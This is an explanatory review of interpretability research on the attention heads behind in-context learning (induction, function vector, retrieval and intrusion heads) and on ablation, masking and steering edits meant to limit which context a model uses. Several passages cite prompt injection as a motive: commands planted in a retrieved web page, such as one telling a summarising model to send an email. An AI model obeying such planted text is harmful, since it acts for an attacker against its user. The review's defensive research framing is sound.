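# Steering or limiting in-context learning by intervening on retrieval circuits

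## What is in-context learning, and which parts of a model carry it out?

In-context learning is any change that the text of a prompt makes to a language model's output without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt labels a dozen sentences, with "foo" after each pleasant experience and "bar" after each unpleasant one. The model then labels a new sentence correctly, although nothing in its training tied those labels to those meanings. The same ability lets a model answer questions about a document in its prompt, but it also means that a stray remark in the document can make the answer wrong.

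Since about 2021, researchers have traced parts of in-context learning to particular attention heads, small components that carry information from one place in a text to another. Several groups have tried to control in-context learning by switching off some of these heads, limiting the information others can access, or adding a signal to the model's internal state. They usually want the model to use some parts of its context and ignore others. For example, someone who connects a model to a search engine wants it to use the facts in the pages it retrieves, but not the filler around them, and especially not any commands a stranger has hidden there.

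Many papers use the term more narrowly, which matters when comparing experiments. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two common senses. In the first, a prompt demonstrates a task with a few input-output examples, and learning is measured by few-shot accuracy, the share of new inputs the model then gets right. The second concerns prediction in general and is measured by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it, for example the 500th compared with the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) calls this quantity the token-loss difference and finds that it depends on different heads from few-shot accuracy. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition that includes any use of earlier text that improves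 later predictions, from remembering a single item to following instructions. The wide sense suits questions of control, since an edit meant to change one use of context can easily affect another.

### From prompt to prediction

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position, as the layers update it, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the vector is the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

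Attention heads and feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions, while feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Most of the models in this research are modest in size, but they still have many heads, with 1,200 in GPT-2 XL and 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum, with a separate direct contribution from every head and every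 feed-forward block. A researcher can therefore say, for example, that a head adds 1.2 to the logit for "Rome" and 0.4 to the logit for "Paris". These figures don't include any effect the head's output has through later layers.

A head's work has two parts, which Elhage and colleagues show to be separable. It reads: at the current position it scores every position so far for relevance, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. And it writes: it takes the vector at each of those positions, transforms it, and adds the weighted total to the current position. In symbols, the output of a head at position $i$ is

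$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on that position, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix, the same for every prompt, that determines what the head passes on. Heavy attention to a word is thus weak evidence about the answer. A head can put most of its weight on a word and still write nothing that bears on the token the model is about to predict.

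### Five uses of context

People say that a model "uses its context" when it does any of the following.

- Continuing a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model favours "sat on the mat". Olsson and colleagues, who give this example, find the same behaviour with random tokens, so meaning is not required.
- Inferring a task from examples. Lampinen and colleagues use the prompt "hello->bonjour thank you->merci goodbye->". Nothing in it names the task, and the right continuation appears nowhere in the text.
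- Looking up a fact. "Visitors to San Francisco should have a sandwich in Dolores Park. What should visitors to San Francisco do?" Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hide a sentence like this one in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text.
- Repeating a word merely because it appeared. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, test prompts such as "Promotion What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The word "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer. They call the effect contextual entrainment, and report that it can raise a distracting token's probability by a factor of 10 to 100, usually from a very low start.
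- Obeying an instruction. "Translate English to French: cheese" calls for "fromage" without a single worked example.

A small set of measurements in *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to limit one of these and keep the rest. The paper records how the logit of "Berlin" after the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" changes when another sentence comes first. "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raises it by 4.8. "The capital of France is Paris" raises it by 1.8, presumably because it works as an example of the task. The irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" lowers it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. A model that could not use the text before the unfinished sentence would avoid these drops but lose the much larger gain from a sentence that states the answer.

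Relevance is also hard to judge. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its leading continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia first, the leading continuations became Spanish ones. A strict relevance filter would have removed that sentence because it contains no fact about Argentina.

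Sometimes lookup itself is the unwanted use. In the same measurements, "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 2.6. This is a knowledge conflict, in which the prompt and the model's stored knowledge give different answers. Here the prompt is wrong, but if the prompt contained a recent news report, the stored answer could well be out of date, so always preferring one source will sometimes give the wrong answer. The problem is sharper with instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker plants commands in material that the model was meant only to read, and these arrive in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. A model that summarises a web page has to look up what the page contains and infer what sort of summary the user wants, without acting on a sentence in the page that tells it to send an email.

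### The heads, and the tests that find them

Researchers name attention heads after the behaviour a test detects in them. A retrieval circuit is a set of heads, identified by experiment, that finds material in the prompt and carries it to the position where the model predicts the answer.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about the previous token into each position, which lets the induction head search for positions whose previous token matches the current one. To test for induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt feed the model 50 random tokens, repeat the same 50, and measure how strongly a head attends from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. They use random tokens so that memorised phrases cannot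 help the model.

The output of a function vector head encodes the task shown by the examples in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) find these heads by first averaging a head's output over many prompts with correct examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. They score the head by how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives separate evidence that copying and task inference use different machinery, describing an induction-type circuit and a distinct "task recognition head".

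Retrieval heads attend to the relevant passage in a long prompt while the model copies from it. Wu and colleagues test for these heads by hiding a sentence in a long prompt. A head counts as copying a token if its strongest attention is on that token in the hidden sentence as the model produces the same token. The head's score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies this way. Only about 3% to 6% of heads score above 0.1, Wu and colleagues' threshold.

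Context heads are attention heads credited with promoting the answer given in the prompt, while memory heads are credited with promoting the answer stored in the model's weights. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, look for both with prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" To score a context head, they run the model on this prompt and on a copy that replaces "Rome" with a meaningless placeholder. They then run the original prompt again, giving the head under test its output from the placeholder run and holding every other head at its output from the first run. If the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" shrinks, that head was helping "Rome". They score memory heads with a similar procedure.

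Entrainment heads are those whose removal reduces the tendency to repeat any token that appeared in the prompt. To find them, Niu and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every head and use gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to search for a small set of heads that, when removed together, raises the correct answer's logit relative to the distracting word's. For questions about capital cities, they found a set of 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. For other kinds of fact, they found different sets of between 30 and 110 heads.

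An intrusion head reads irrelevant text and at the same time gives less support to the correct answer. Kukreja and colleagues run each question alone and then after an irrelevant passage. They score a head by

$$s = \text{mean}\big[\, a \cdot \max(0,\; D_{\text{alone}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}) \,\big],$$

where $a$ is the attention that the head pays to the passage and $D$ is its direct contribution to the correct answer's logit. A head scores high only if it does both things, and a head whose support for the answer rises scores zero.

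Heads get these labels by passing tests, and one head can pass several. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. The two sets had no overlap in seven of their twelve models and 5% to 15% overlap in the rest, but the function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. None of the twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads in the comparison by Kukreja and colleagues belongs to the entrainment set, despite the similar names. Niu and colleagues argue that fixed roles such as "context head" are too rigid, because the sets of heads they found change with the type of fact. None of these tests measures whether a model obeys a command planted in a document, so anyone editing heads to defend against prompt injection has to use heads found for another purpose or start with a new test.

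The effect of any edit will depend on how many heads share the work. Todd and colleagues get strong effects from ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. Gao and Gao traced the "foo" and "bar" task through three models of three to four billion parameters and found the work spread over many more heads. About twenty middle-layer heads copy the class of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, into the label that follows it. Some ninety heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy out the matching labels. About two dozen others suppress whichever label came last, which corrects a bias towards recent text. No single head adds more than 0.2 to the answer's logit, so a typical answer needs at least seven of them, and editing one would change very little.

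### Ways to intervene

The bluntest edit is ablation, which replaces a head's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts, which removes what was specific to the current prompt and keeps what is common across prompts. Yin and Steinhardt prefer mean ablation because later layers haven't been trained with a head's output set to zero, and damage from that unfamiliar input could be mistaken for evidence that the head mattered. The results of mean ablation can depend on which prompts are averaged. With either method, a drop in accuracy after ablating twenty chosen heads means little unless it is compared with the effect of ablating twenty random heads.

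Scaling multiplies a head's output by a number. Zero gives zero ablation, one leaves the head unchanged, and a number above one amplifies it. Gao and Gao found that in a circuit spread across many heads, amplifying a few could not replace the others.

Attention masking stops a head from reading chosen tokens without disabling the rest of the head. The usual method removes those tokens before softmax, so the weights on the remaining tokens increase to sum to 1. Someone has to specify which tokens to block. Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that their mask needs the position of the context as an input and cannot itself determine what is relevant.

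Activation steering leaves the heads in place and adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Todd and colleagues summed their ten heads' average outputs on a task to make a "function vector", then added it to the residual stream while GPT-J processed an input with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. They counted only inputs that the model already answered correctly when given ten examples, so the figure measures how much of an existing skill the vector can recover.

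Training changes the model's weights. For instance, a developer can train a model on questions surrounded by irrelevant passages until it answers them as well as it answers the same questions alone. The trained model needs no edits at run time, but the new behaviour may also depend on parts of the model other than the attention heads the developer meant to change.

The papers' vocabulary is inconsistent. Gao and Gao use "knockout" for mean ablation, while Kukreja and colleagues also use it for attention masking. Jin and colleagues "prune" heads by setting their output to zero, and Niu and colleagues do the same when they "turn off" heads. Mean ablation, attention masking and zeroing can have quite different effects on the same head.

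### One head in numbers

In a prompt with a context and a question, a hypothetical attention head at the last position puts 0.6 of its attention on the context and 0.4 on the question. The information it moves from the context adds 1.2 to the logit of a wrong answer, and the information it moves from the question adds 0.4 to the logit of the right one.

| Edit | Added to the wrong answer | Added to the right answer |
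|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Halving the output | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Masking the context | 0 | 1.0 |

Zero ablation removes both the head's harmful and helpful contributions. Halving the output keeps the wrong answer three times as strong as the right one. Masking the context works better than either because the remaining attention is renormalised. All of the attention then goes to the question, and its contribution grows from 0.4 to 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1.0. Deleting the context's contribution without renormalising would leave the right answer at 0.4. In general, if $a$ is the attention on the blocked text and $U$ is what the head writes from everything else, the masked head writes $U/(1-a)$. Kukreja and colleagues tested the removal and the amplification separately in real intrusion heads. Removing the context's contribution accounted for most of the reduction in the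 distracting words' influence, while amplifying the remainder strengthened the right answer.

The arithmetic also suggests how a sentence about computers can weaken the answer "Berlin" without contributing anything against it. Without the context, this head would have put all its attention on the question and contributed 1.0 towards the right answer. The context took 0.6 of that attention, so the contribution fell to 0.4. Kukreja and colleagues report a similar pattern in intrusion heads. They found that the heads' output from the irrelevant text has almost no direct effect on the correct answer's logit, and that the loss comes from weaker contributions from the question.

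The table omits mean ablation because its result depends on which prompts are averaged, and steering because the added vector can be any size, regardless of the head's output. The table also assumes that the head's inputs are fixed and shows only the head's direct effect, but in a running model later layers react to the change and sometimes compensate for it.

If the context had been correct, its 1.2 would also have gone to the right answer. Without the mask, the head would add 1.6 to that answer, and the same mask would reduce this to 1.0.

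## Does switching off induction or function vector heads stop learning from examples?

Researchers first attributed in-context learning to induction heads because removing them from very small models eliminated most of the benefit of context. They later attributed much of few-shot accuracy to function vector heads instead, based on experiments that used models of up to 7 billion parameters and added a control missing from the earlier work. Induction heads still matter for some few-shot tasks and for prediction in ordinary text.

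### The first ablations, in models of one to six layers

Olsson and colleagues trained twelve small transformers with one to six layers, half of them without feed-forward blocks. They zeroed one head at a time and measured how much lower the loss was at token 500 than at token 50, using 10,000 passages. In an intact model with at least two layers, the difference is about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss), which means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

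They ran each passage twice. On the first run they recorded every head's attention weights. On the second they zeroed the chosen head and made the others reuse their recorded weights. Later heads therefore read from the same positions as before and lost only the information the missing head would have supplied.

This procedure gives clear results in a model without feed-forward blocks. Apart from a rescaling, the logits of such a model are the sum of the heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token. That term can't carry information from earlier text, so the heads must supply all of the in-context learning, and almost all of it came from the induction heads.

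Feed-forward blocks make it harder to judge a head's importance by removing it. Removing a head changes the typical input to a later block, which can stop some of its neurons from working properly and make the head look important even if it carried nothing useful. A block may also draw on two heads but need only one, so removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. For these reasons, Olsson and colleagues called their evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward blocks. They ran no ablations on their larger models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than the size of the model.

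Surprisingly, removing most of the other heads in the attention-only models increased in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so an edit that damages the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. With made-up numbers, suppose the loss is 3.0 at position 50 and 2.6 at position 500, a difference of 0.4. An ablation that raises these losses to 3.4 and 2.8 increases the difference to 0.6, although the model now predicts both tokens worse. A token-loss difference is therefore hard to interpret without the two losses used to calculate it.

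The evidence about larger models came partly from examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the random-token test for induction and also worked on a task much closer to few-shot learning. The text for this task had lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the right positions in earlier lines of the same type. Olsson and colleagues could reasonably guess that heads like this one are responsible for few-shot learning in general, but they had not tested this by removing the heads.

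### Removing ten heads out of a thousand

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this by ablating induction heads in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix matching score, a test for induction heads that uses repeated random tokens, then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B). As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, so that differences between layers could not explain the result.

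Their main tasks use patterns a model is unlikely to know from training. Each prompt labels sequences "Foo" if they follow a pattern and "Bar" if they don't. The table gives Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy after ten examples, where guessing would score 50. In the last task, "Bar" marks a different kind of pair, a piece of furniture followed by a profession.

| Pattern labelled "Foo" | Intact model | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
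|---|---|---|---|---|
| X H X H | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| V D D D | 91.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| X B V B X | 80.4 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit, then animal | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

Ten heads account for most of the model's ability to tell "X H X H" from random letters. The fruit-and-animal task is less affected, perhaps because the model can rely on the meanings of the words. InternLM2-20B's scores on the letter tasks fell less: removing 3% of its heads lowered them by 15 to 21 points, while the random control lowered them by less than 5. On a harder version of the word task with four labels, its score fell from 77.3% to 41.3%.

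Crosbie and Shutova also tried attention masking on the same heads. They stopped each token from reading the tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of the same kind, and left the heads otherwise intact. On the "X H X H" task, masking 3% of the heads lowered accuracy in Llama-3-8B to 58.7%, slightly less damage than removing them. In InternLM2-20B, masking lowered accuracy more than removal did (to 61.2%, against 72.5%). They conclude that these heads contribute mainly through the induction pattern. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because in the letter tasks the mask covers the labels of the examples. At the final colon, where the model has to answer, a masked head can't read any label, which would presumably disable a function vector head as well.

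For ordinary language tasks, the benefit of examples is the accuracy that ten examples add over none. Removing the top 1% of heads from Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8% when the task was to separate subjective from objective sentences, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. For sentiment analysis the cut was 113%, so the edited model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between targeted and random removal. On the other tasks that benefited from examples, removing the top heads lowered accuracy with ten examples more than it lowered accuracy with none, which is some evidence that the removal affects learning from examples in particular.

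### Two scores and a fairer comparison

Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed had some second role. Yin and Steinhardt did, in twelve models: seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. The induction score adds up the attention that head $h$ pays in the repeated-token test, where $r_i$ is a random token and $r'_i$ its repeat:

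$$S_{\text{ind}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_h(r'_i \to r_{i+1}).$$

They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

The function vector score comes from the test with shuffled examples. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer and $\bar h_t$ the head's average output over intact prompts for task $t$, then

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h := \bar h_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

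If a model gives the correct answer a 5% probability after a shuffled prompt, and replacing the head's output with its average output raises that to 12%, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.

Each test prompt contained ten worked examples and one new input. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find function vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, with 100 prompts per task. They then mean-ablated 1% to 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

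In this first round, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. But removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and the gap between the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads narrowed as more heads were removed.

The trouble is that function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, removing the top 10% by induction score takes out 102 heads, and many function vector heads will be among them. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with an exclusion control:

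1. Rank all the heads by each score.
2. Protect the top 2% by function vector score (about 20 heads in Pythia 6.9B).
3. Go down the induction ranking, skipping the protected heads, until the required number of heads is reached.
4. Mean-ablate those heads and measure few-shot accuracy.
5. Do the same in reverse, removing function vector heads while protecting the top 2% by induction score, and compare both results with the removal of random heads.

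With this control, removing induction heads from models of more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. So most of the apparent effect of induction heads on these tasks came from heads that score well on both tests.

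The protection is only partial, since heads just outside the top 2% by function vector score can still be removed along with the induction heads. But that should make induction heads look more important than they are, and removing them still did no more damage than removing random heads. A more serious objection is that the comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because they are chosen for their effect on few-shot answers and then tested on few-shot tasks, whereas induction heads are chosen only by their attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for finding and testing the heads only partly solves this problem.

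Training history may explain why induction and function vector scores are correlated. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function vector scores had high induction scores earlier, which declined as their function vector scores rose. They found no head that changed from a function vector head to an induction head. They favor the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the more complicated function vector mechanism. Alternatively, function vector heads might do both induction and something else. In that case, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still impairs learning from examples.

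### A second measure gives the opposite answer

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with the exclusion control but measured the token-loss difference instead. In models of 345 million parameters or more, this reversed the ranking: removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either set had little more effect than removing random heads.

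The reversal makes sense because copying names and phrases helps prediction more as an ordinary text gets longer. Olsson and colleagues looked at a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed in training. Afterwards, the model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared several times, and worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". A prompt with ten pairs of opposites needs something other than copying, since the answer to the eleventh usually hasn't followed the same word earlier in the prompt.

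The reversal also arises partly because the token-loss difference is a subtraction between positions 50 and 500, so damage that is equally large at both cancels out. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) applied the same exclusion control to models of about 3 billion parameters, removed 9% of the heads, and reported the loss at each position as well as the difference. In a standard model, removing function vector heads raised the loss soon after the start of the text, and the damage then stayed roughly constant. Removing induction heads did less damage at first and more as the text went on, but the damage remained smaller throughout the 4,096 tokens tested. The token-loss difference still fell more when induction heads were removed.

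Removing function vector heads to stop few-shot learning also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the token-loss difference reflects little of that decline.

### Models that reuse their layers

Kapl and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a model's construction changes its reliance on each kind of head. They compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

- a standard model with 36 separate layers
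- a *depth-grown* model, which started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36, with the copies then training independently
- a *looped* model, which runs one block of eight layers twice in each pass and so gets 36 layers of computation from 28 layers of weights

Both unusual models made better use of context by several measures. For example, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model ended up about seven points ahead of the standard one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

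In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the standard model on both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference. Late in the text, removing induction heads came to do more damage to these two models than removing function vector heads did.

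In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them come from just two of those four. Heads with the same origin sit at the same position in layers a multiple of four apart. Someone editing such a model would have to find several near-copies of the same head, because removing one could leave the others working.

Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. Still, the balance that Yin and Steinhardt found in standard models probably isn't a fixed property of transformers, and training methods that promote induction could also shift it.

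### Tasks that do depend on induction heads

The exclusion control doesn't fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. They removed as few as ten heads, all from the very top of the induction ranking. In the twelve models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, few or none of the heads ranked that high are also function vector heads, though Llama-3-8B was not one of the twelve and could be different. The tasks seem a more likely explanation. To label a string of letters "Foo" or "Bar", a model can find earlier strings of the same form and copy their label, which is close to what an induction head does. Gao and Gao's circuit for labelling pleasant and unpleasant sentences also works by matching and copying labels. This explanation remains a guess because neither Crosbie and Shutova nor Yin and Steinhardt tested the letter tasks by removing induction heads while leaving function vector heads intact.

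Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, show more closely what goes wrong on these tasks by reporting results for the two labels separately. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. With ten examples in the prompt, zeroing the top 3% of induction heads reduced the share of "X H X H" strings that the model labelled correctly by 77 percentage points, but raised the share for random strings by 15 points. On all five of their tasks, the edited model lost between 53 and 77 points on inputs with the pattern and gained on inputs without it, apparently because it became less likely to report a pattern. An overall accuracy near 50%, like those in the table above, can conceal this, because a model that answers "Bar" every time gets half of a balanced test right.

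Doan and colleagues compared these heads with *repetition neurons*, feed-forward neurons that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. They identified these neurons using 1,000 texts in which the model had fallen into a loop, comparing each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the loop began with its average over the 30 tokens after. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons and 1,024 heads, so editing neurons in principle allows much finer changes.

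The effect depended on depth. Zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered scores by 38 to 68 points on inputs with the pattern, while zeroing 250 in the middle layers lowered them by at most 7. When Doan and colleagues removed both the late neurons and the induction heads, scores fell by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. They describe this as a cascade in which induction heads detect the pattern and the neurons then enforce it. But the extra damage from removing the neurons suggests that they also receive information about the pattern by some other route, because if they acted only on a signal from the heads, removing them as well should have made no further difference.

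Silencing the middle-layer neurons is a modest but practical form of control. It reduced unwanted repetition in generated text while mostly preserving few-shot performance. In translation tests, it lowered BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, by less than one point, whereas silencing the late neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points. Removing induction heads also reduced repetition, but removing more than the top 3% made it increase again. Removing random heads reduced repetition to some extent too.

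### Controlling which earlier passage the model copies

Simple induction fails when the same word has been followed by several different words earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, for example, the correct word after the next "San" depends on which city is under discussion. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

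Saanum and colleagues built sequences out of a few random tokens arranged in several fixed orders, such as *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*, and repeated these blocks in random order. In the second block *c* leads to *a*, and in the third it leads to *b*, so the model has to work out which block it is in. All three models learned to do so from the sequence alone. Zeroing all of the induction heads brought the two smaller models down to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect. This suggests that induction heads are nearly indispensable for copying unfamiliar patterns, though this study did not exempt function vector heads from the zeroing either.

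They also found *context matching heads*, which supply the missing information about context. To identify them, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current block was the same type as the previous one. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for several heads. They then zeroed one of these heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the copy from the right kind of block.

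Zeroing all the context matching heads sharply reduced accuracy in all three models, while zeroing random heads again caused much smaller losses. Ablating induction heads removes both the tendency to copy and the choice of what to copy, whereas this edit removes only the choice, which is the more useful of the two. A model that copies without regard to context would probably be more prone to distraction, so strengthening these heads might make more sense for control than removing them. Saanum and colleagues did not try this. They did look at 32 English prompts, such as the one about San Antonio, and found that some later induction heads favoured the right continuation, but they ablated nothing in that test.

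### What each edit limits

In these experiments, switching off a set of heads never stops learning from examples entirely. Switching off each set limits a different part of that learning and has different side effects.

| Edit | What the model loses | What largely survives | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing induction heads | Copying of unfamiliar patterns; some of the gain in prediction late in a text | Few-shot accuracy on many language tasks, in models above 1 billion parameters that keep their top function vector heads | Up to 20 billion parameters; up to 7 billion with the exclusion control |
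| Removing function vector heads | Few-shot accuracy; some general prediction | The gain in prediction between early and late text | 70 million to 7 billion parameters |
| Removing context matching heads | The choice between earlier contexts | The tendency to copy | 0.5 to 3 billion parameters |
| Silencing late repetition neurons | Recognition of patterns; translation quality | Recognition of inputs without a pattern | 7 to 13 billion parameters |

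Function vector heads are the better target for stopping a model from inferring a task from examples, and induction heads are the better target for stopping verbatim copying. Researchers can also restore a task by adding the outputs of function vector heads back to a model. Switching off either type of head is not very selective. Without function vector heads, ordinary prediction gets worse throughout a text, and without induction heads, a model can stop reporting obvious patterns.

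Although several models have been tested, there is limited evidence on how model size affects the results. Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads mattered more in larger models, but they tested none above 7 billion parameters. Crosbie and Shutova, and Doan and colleagues, removed heads from larger models, but neither group excluded function vector heads from removal. Performance on the letter tasks fell less in InternLM2-20B, the largest of those models, than in Llama-3-8B. This could mean that induction heads matter less in larger models, or only that the two models differ in some other way.

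## Does switching off retrieval heads stop a model finding facts in its prompt?

Switching off enough retrieval heads can stop a model from finding a sentence or a random code hidden in a long text. It has much less effect on ordinary questions about a document. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 70% of such questions correctly with all its heads and 57% with 100 switched off. Switching off these heads also makes the model worse at step-by-step reasoning and following instructions.

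Papers on retrieval heads usually call this "masking", but they mean ablation of the whole head.

### The retrieval score

A head's retrieval score is the share of a hidden sentence that it copies, so a head that copies nine of a sentence's ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, varying the length of the surrounding text and the position of the sentence. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer from memory.

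Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. Further training for long texts or chat barely changed which heads scored highly, with a correlation above 0.8 between the scores of a base model and its descendants. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, so a list of heads made for one family is useless for another. The share of heads that qualify as retrieval heads also depends on a model's design. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained matched models that differed in the number and width of their heads. The number of retrieval heads stayed roughly the same, so they made up a larger share in the models with fewer, wider heads.

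When Wu and colleagues switched off 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest retrieval heads off, a model might include the sandwich in San Francisco from the hidden sentence but leave out Dolores Park. With more off, its answer was still fluent but named the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

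They then tried more realistic tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct. On questions about news articles too recent for the model to have memorised, switching off retrieval heads lowered F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another. On three sets of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, switching them off made little difference when the model gave only an answer. Accuracy fell sharply when the model reasoned step by step, which makes sense because each step refers back to the question and to earlier steps. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) also found a clearer difference between the effects of switching off chosen and random heads when models reasoned first. Without reasoning, though, its models got only 13% to 29% of answers right even when intact, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

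### A total collapse and a partial one

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) ran a stricter version of the hidden-sentence test. A sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of book text gave a passphrase of five random characters, which the model had to reproduce exactly.

| Model | Heads switched off | Intact | Retrieval heads off | Same number of random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
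| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 784 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

One wrong character counts as a complete failure, so OLMo-2's score of zero doesn't show that the model retrieved none of the passphrase. The random control is still convincing, because switching off 87 other heads caused no errors.

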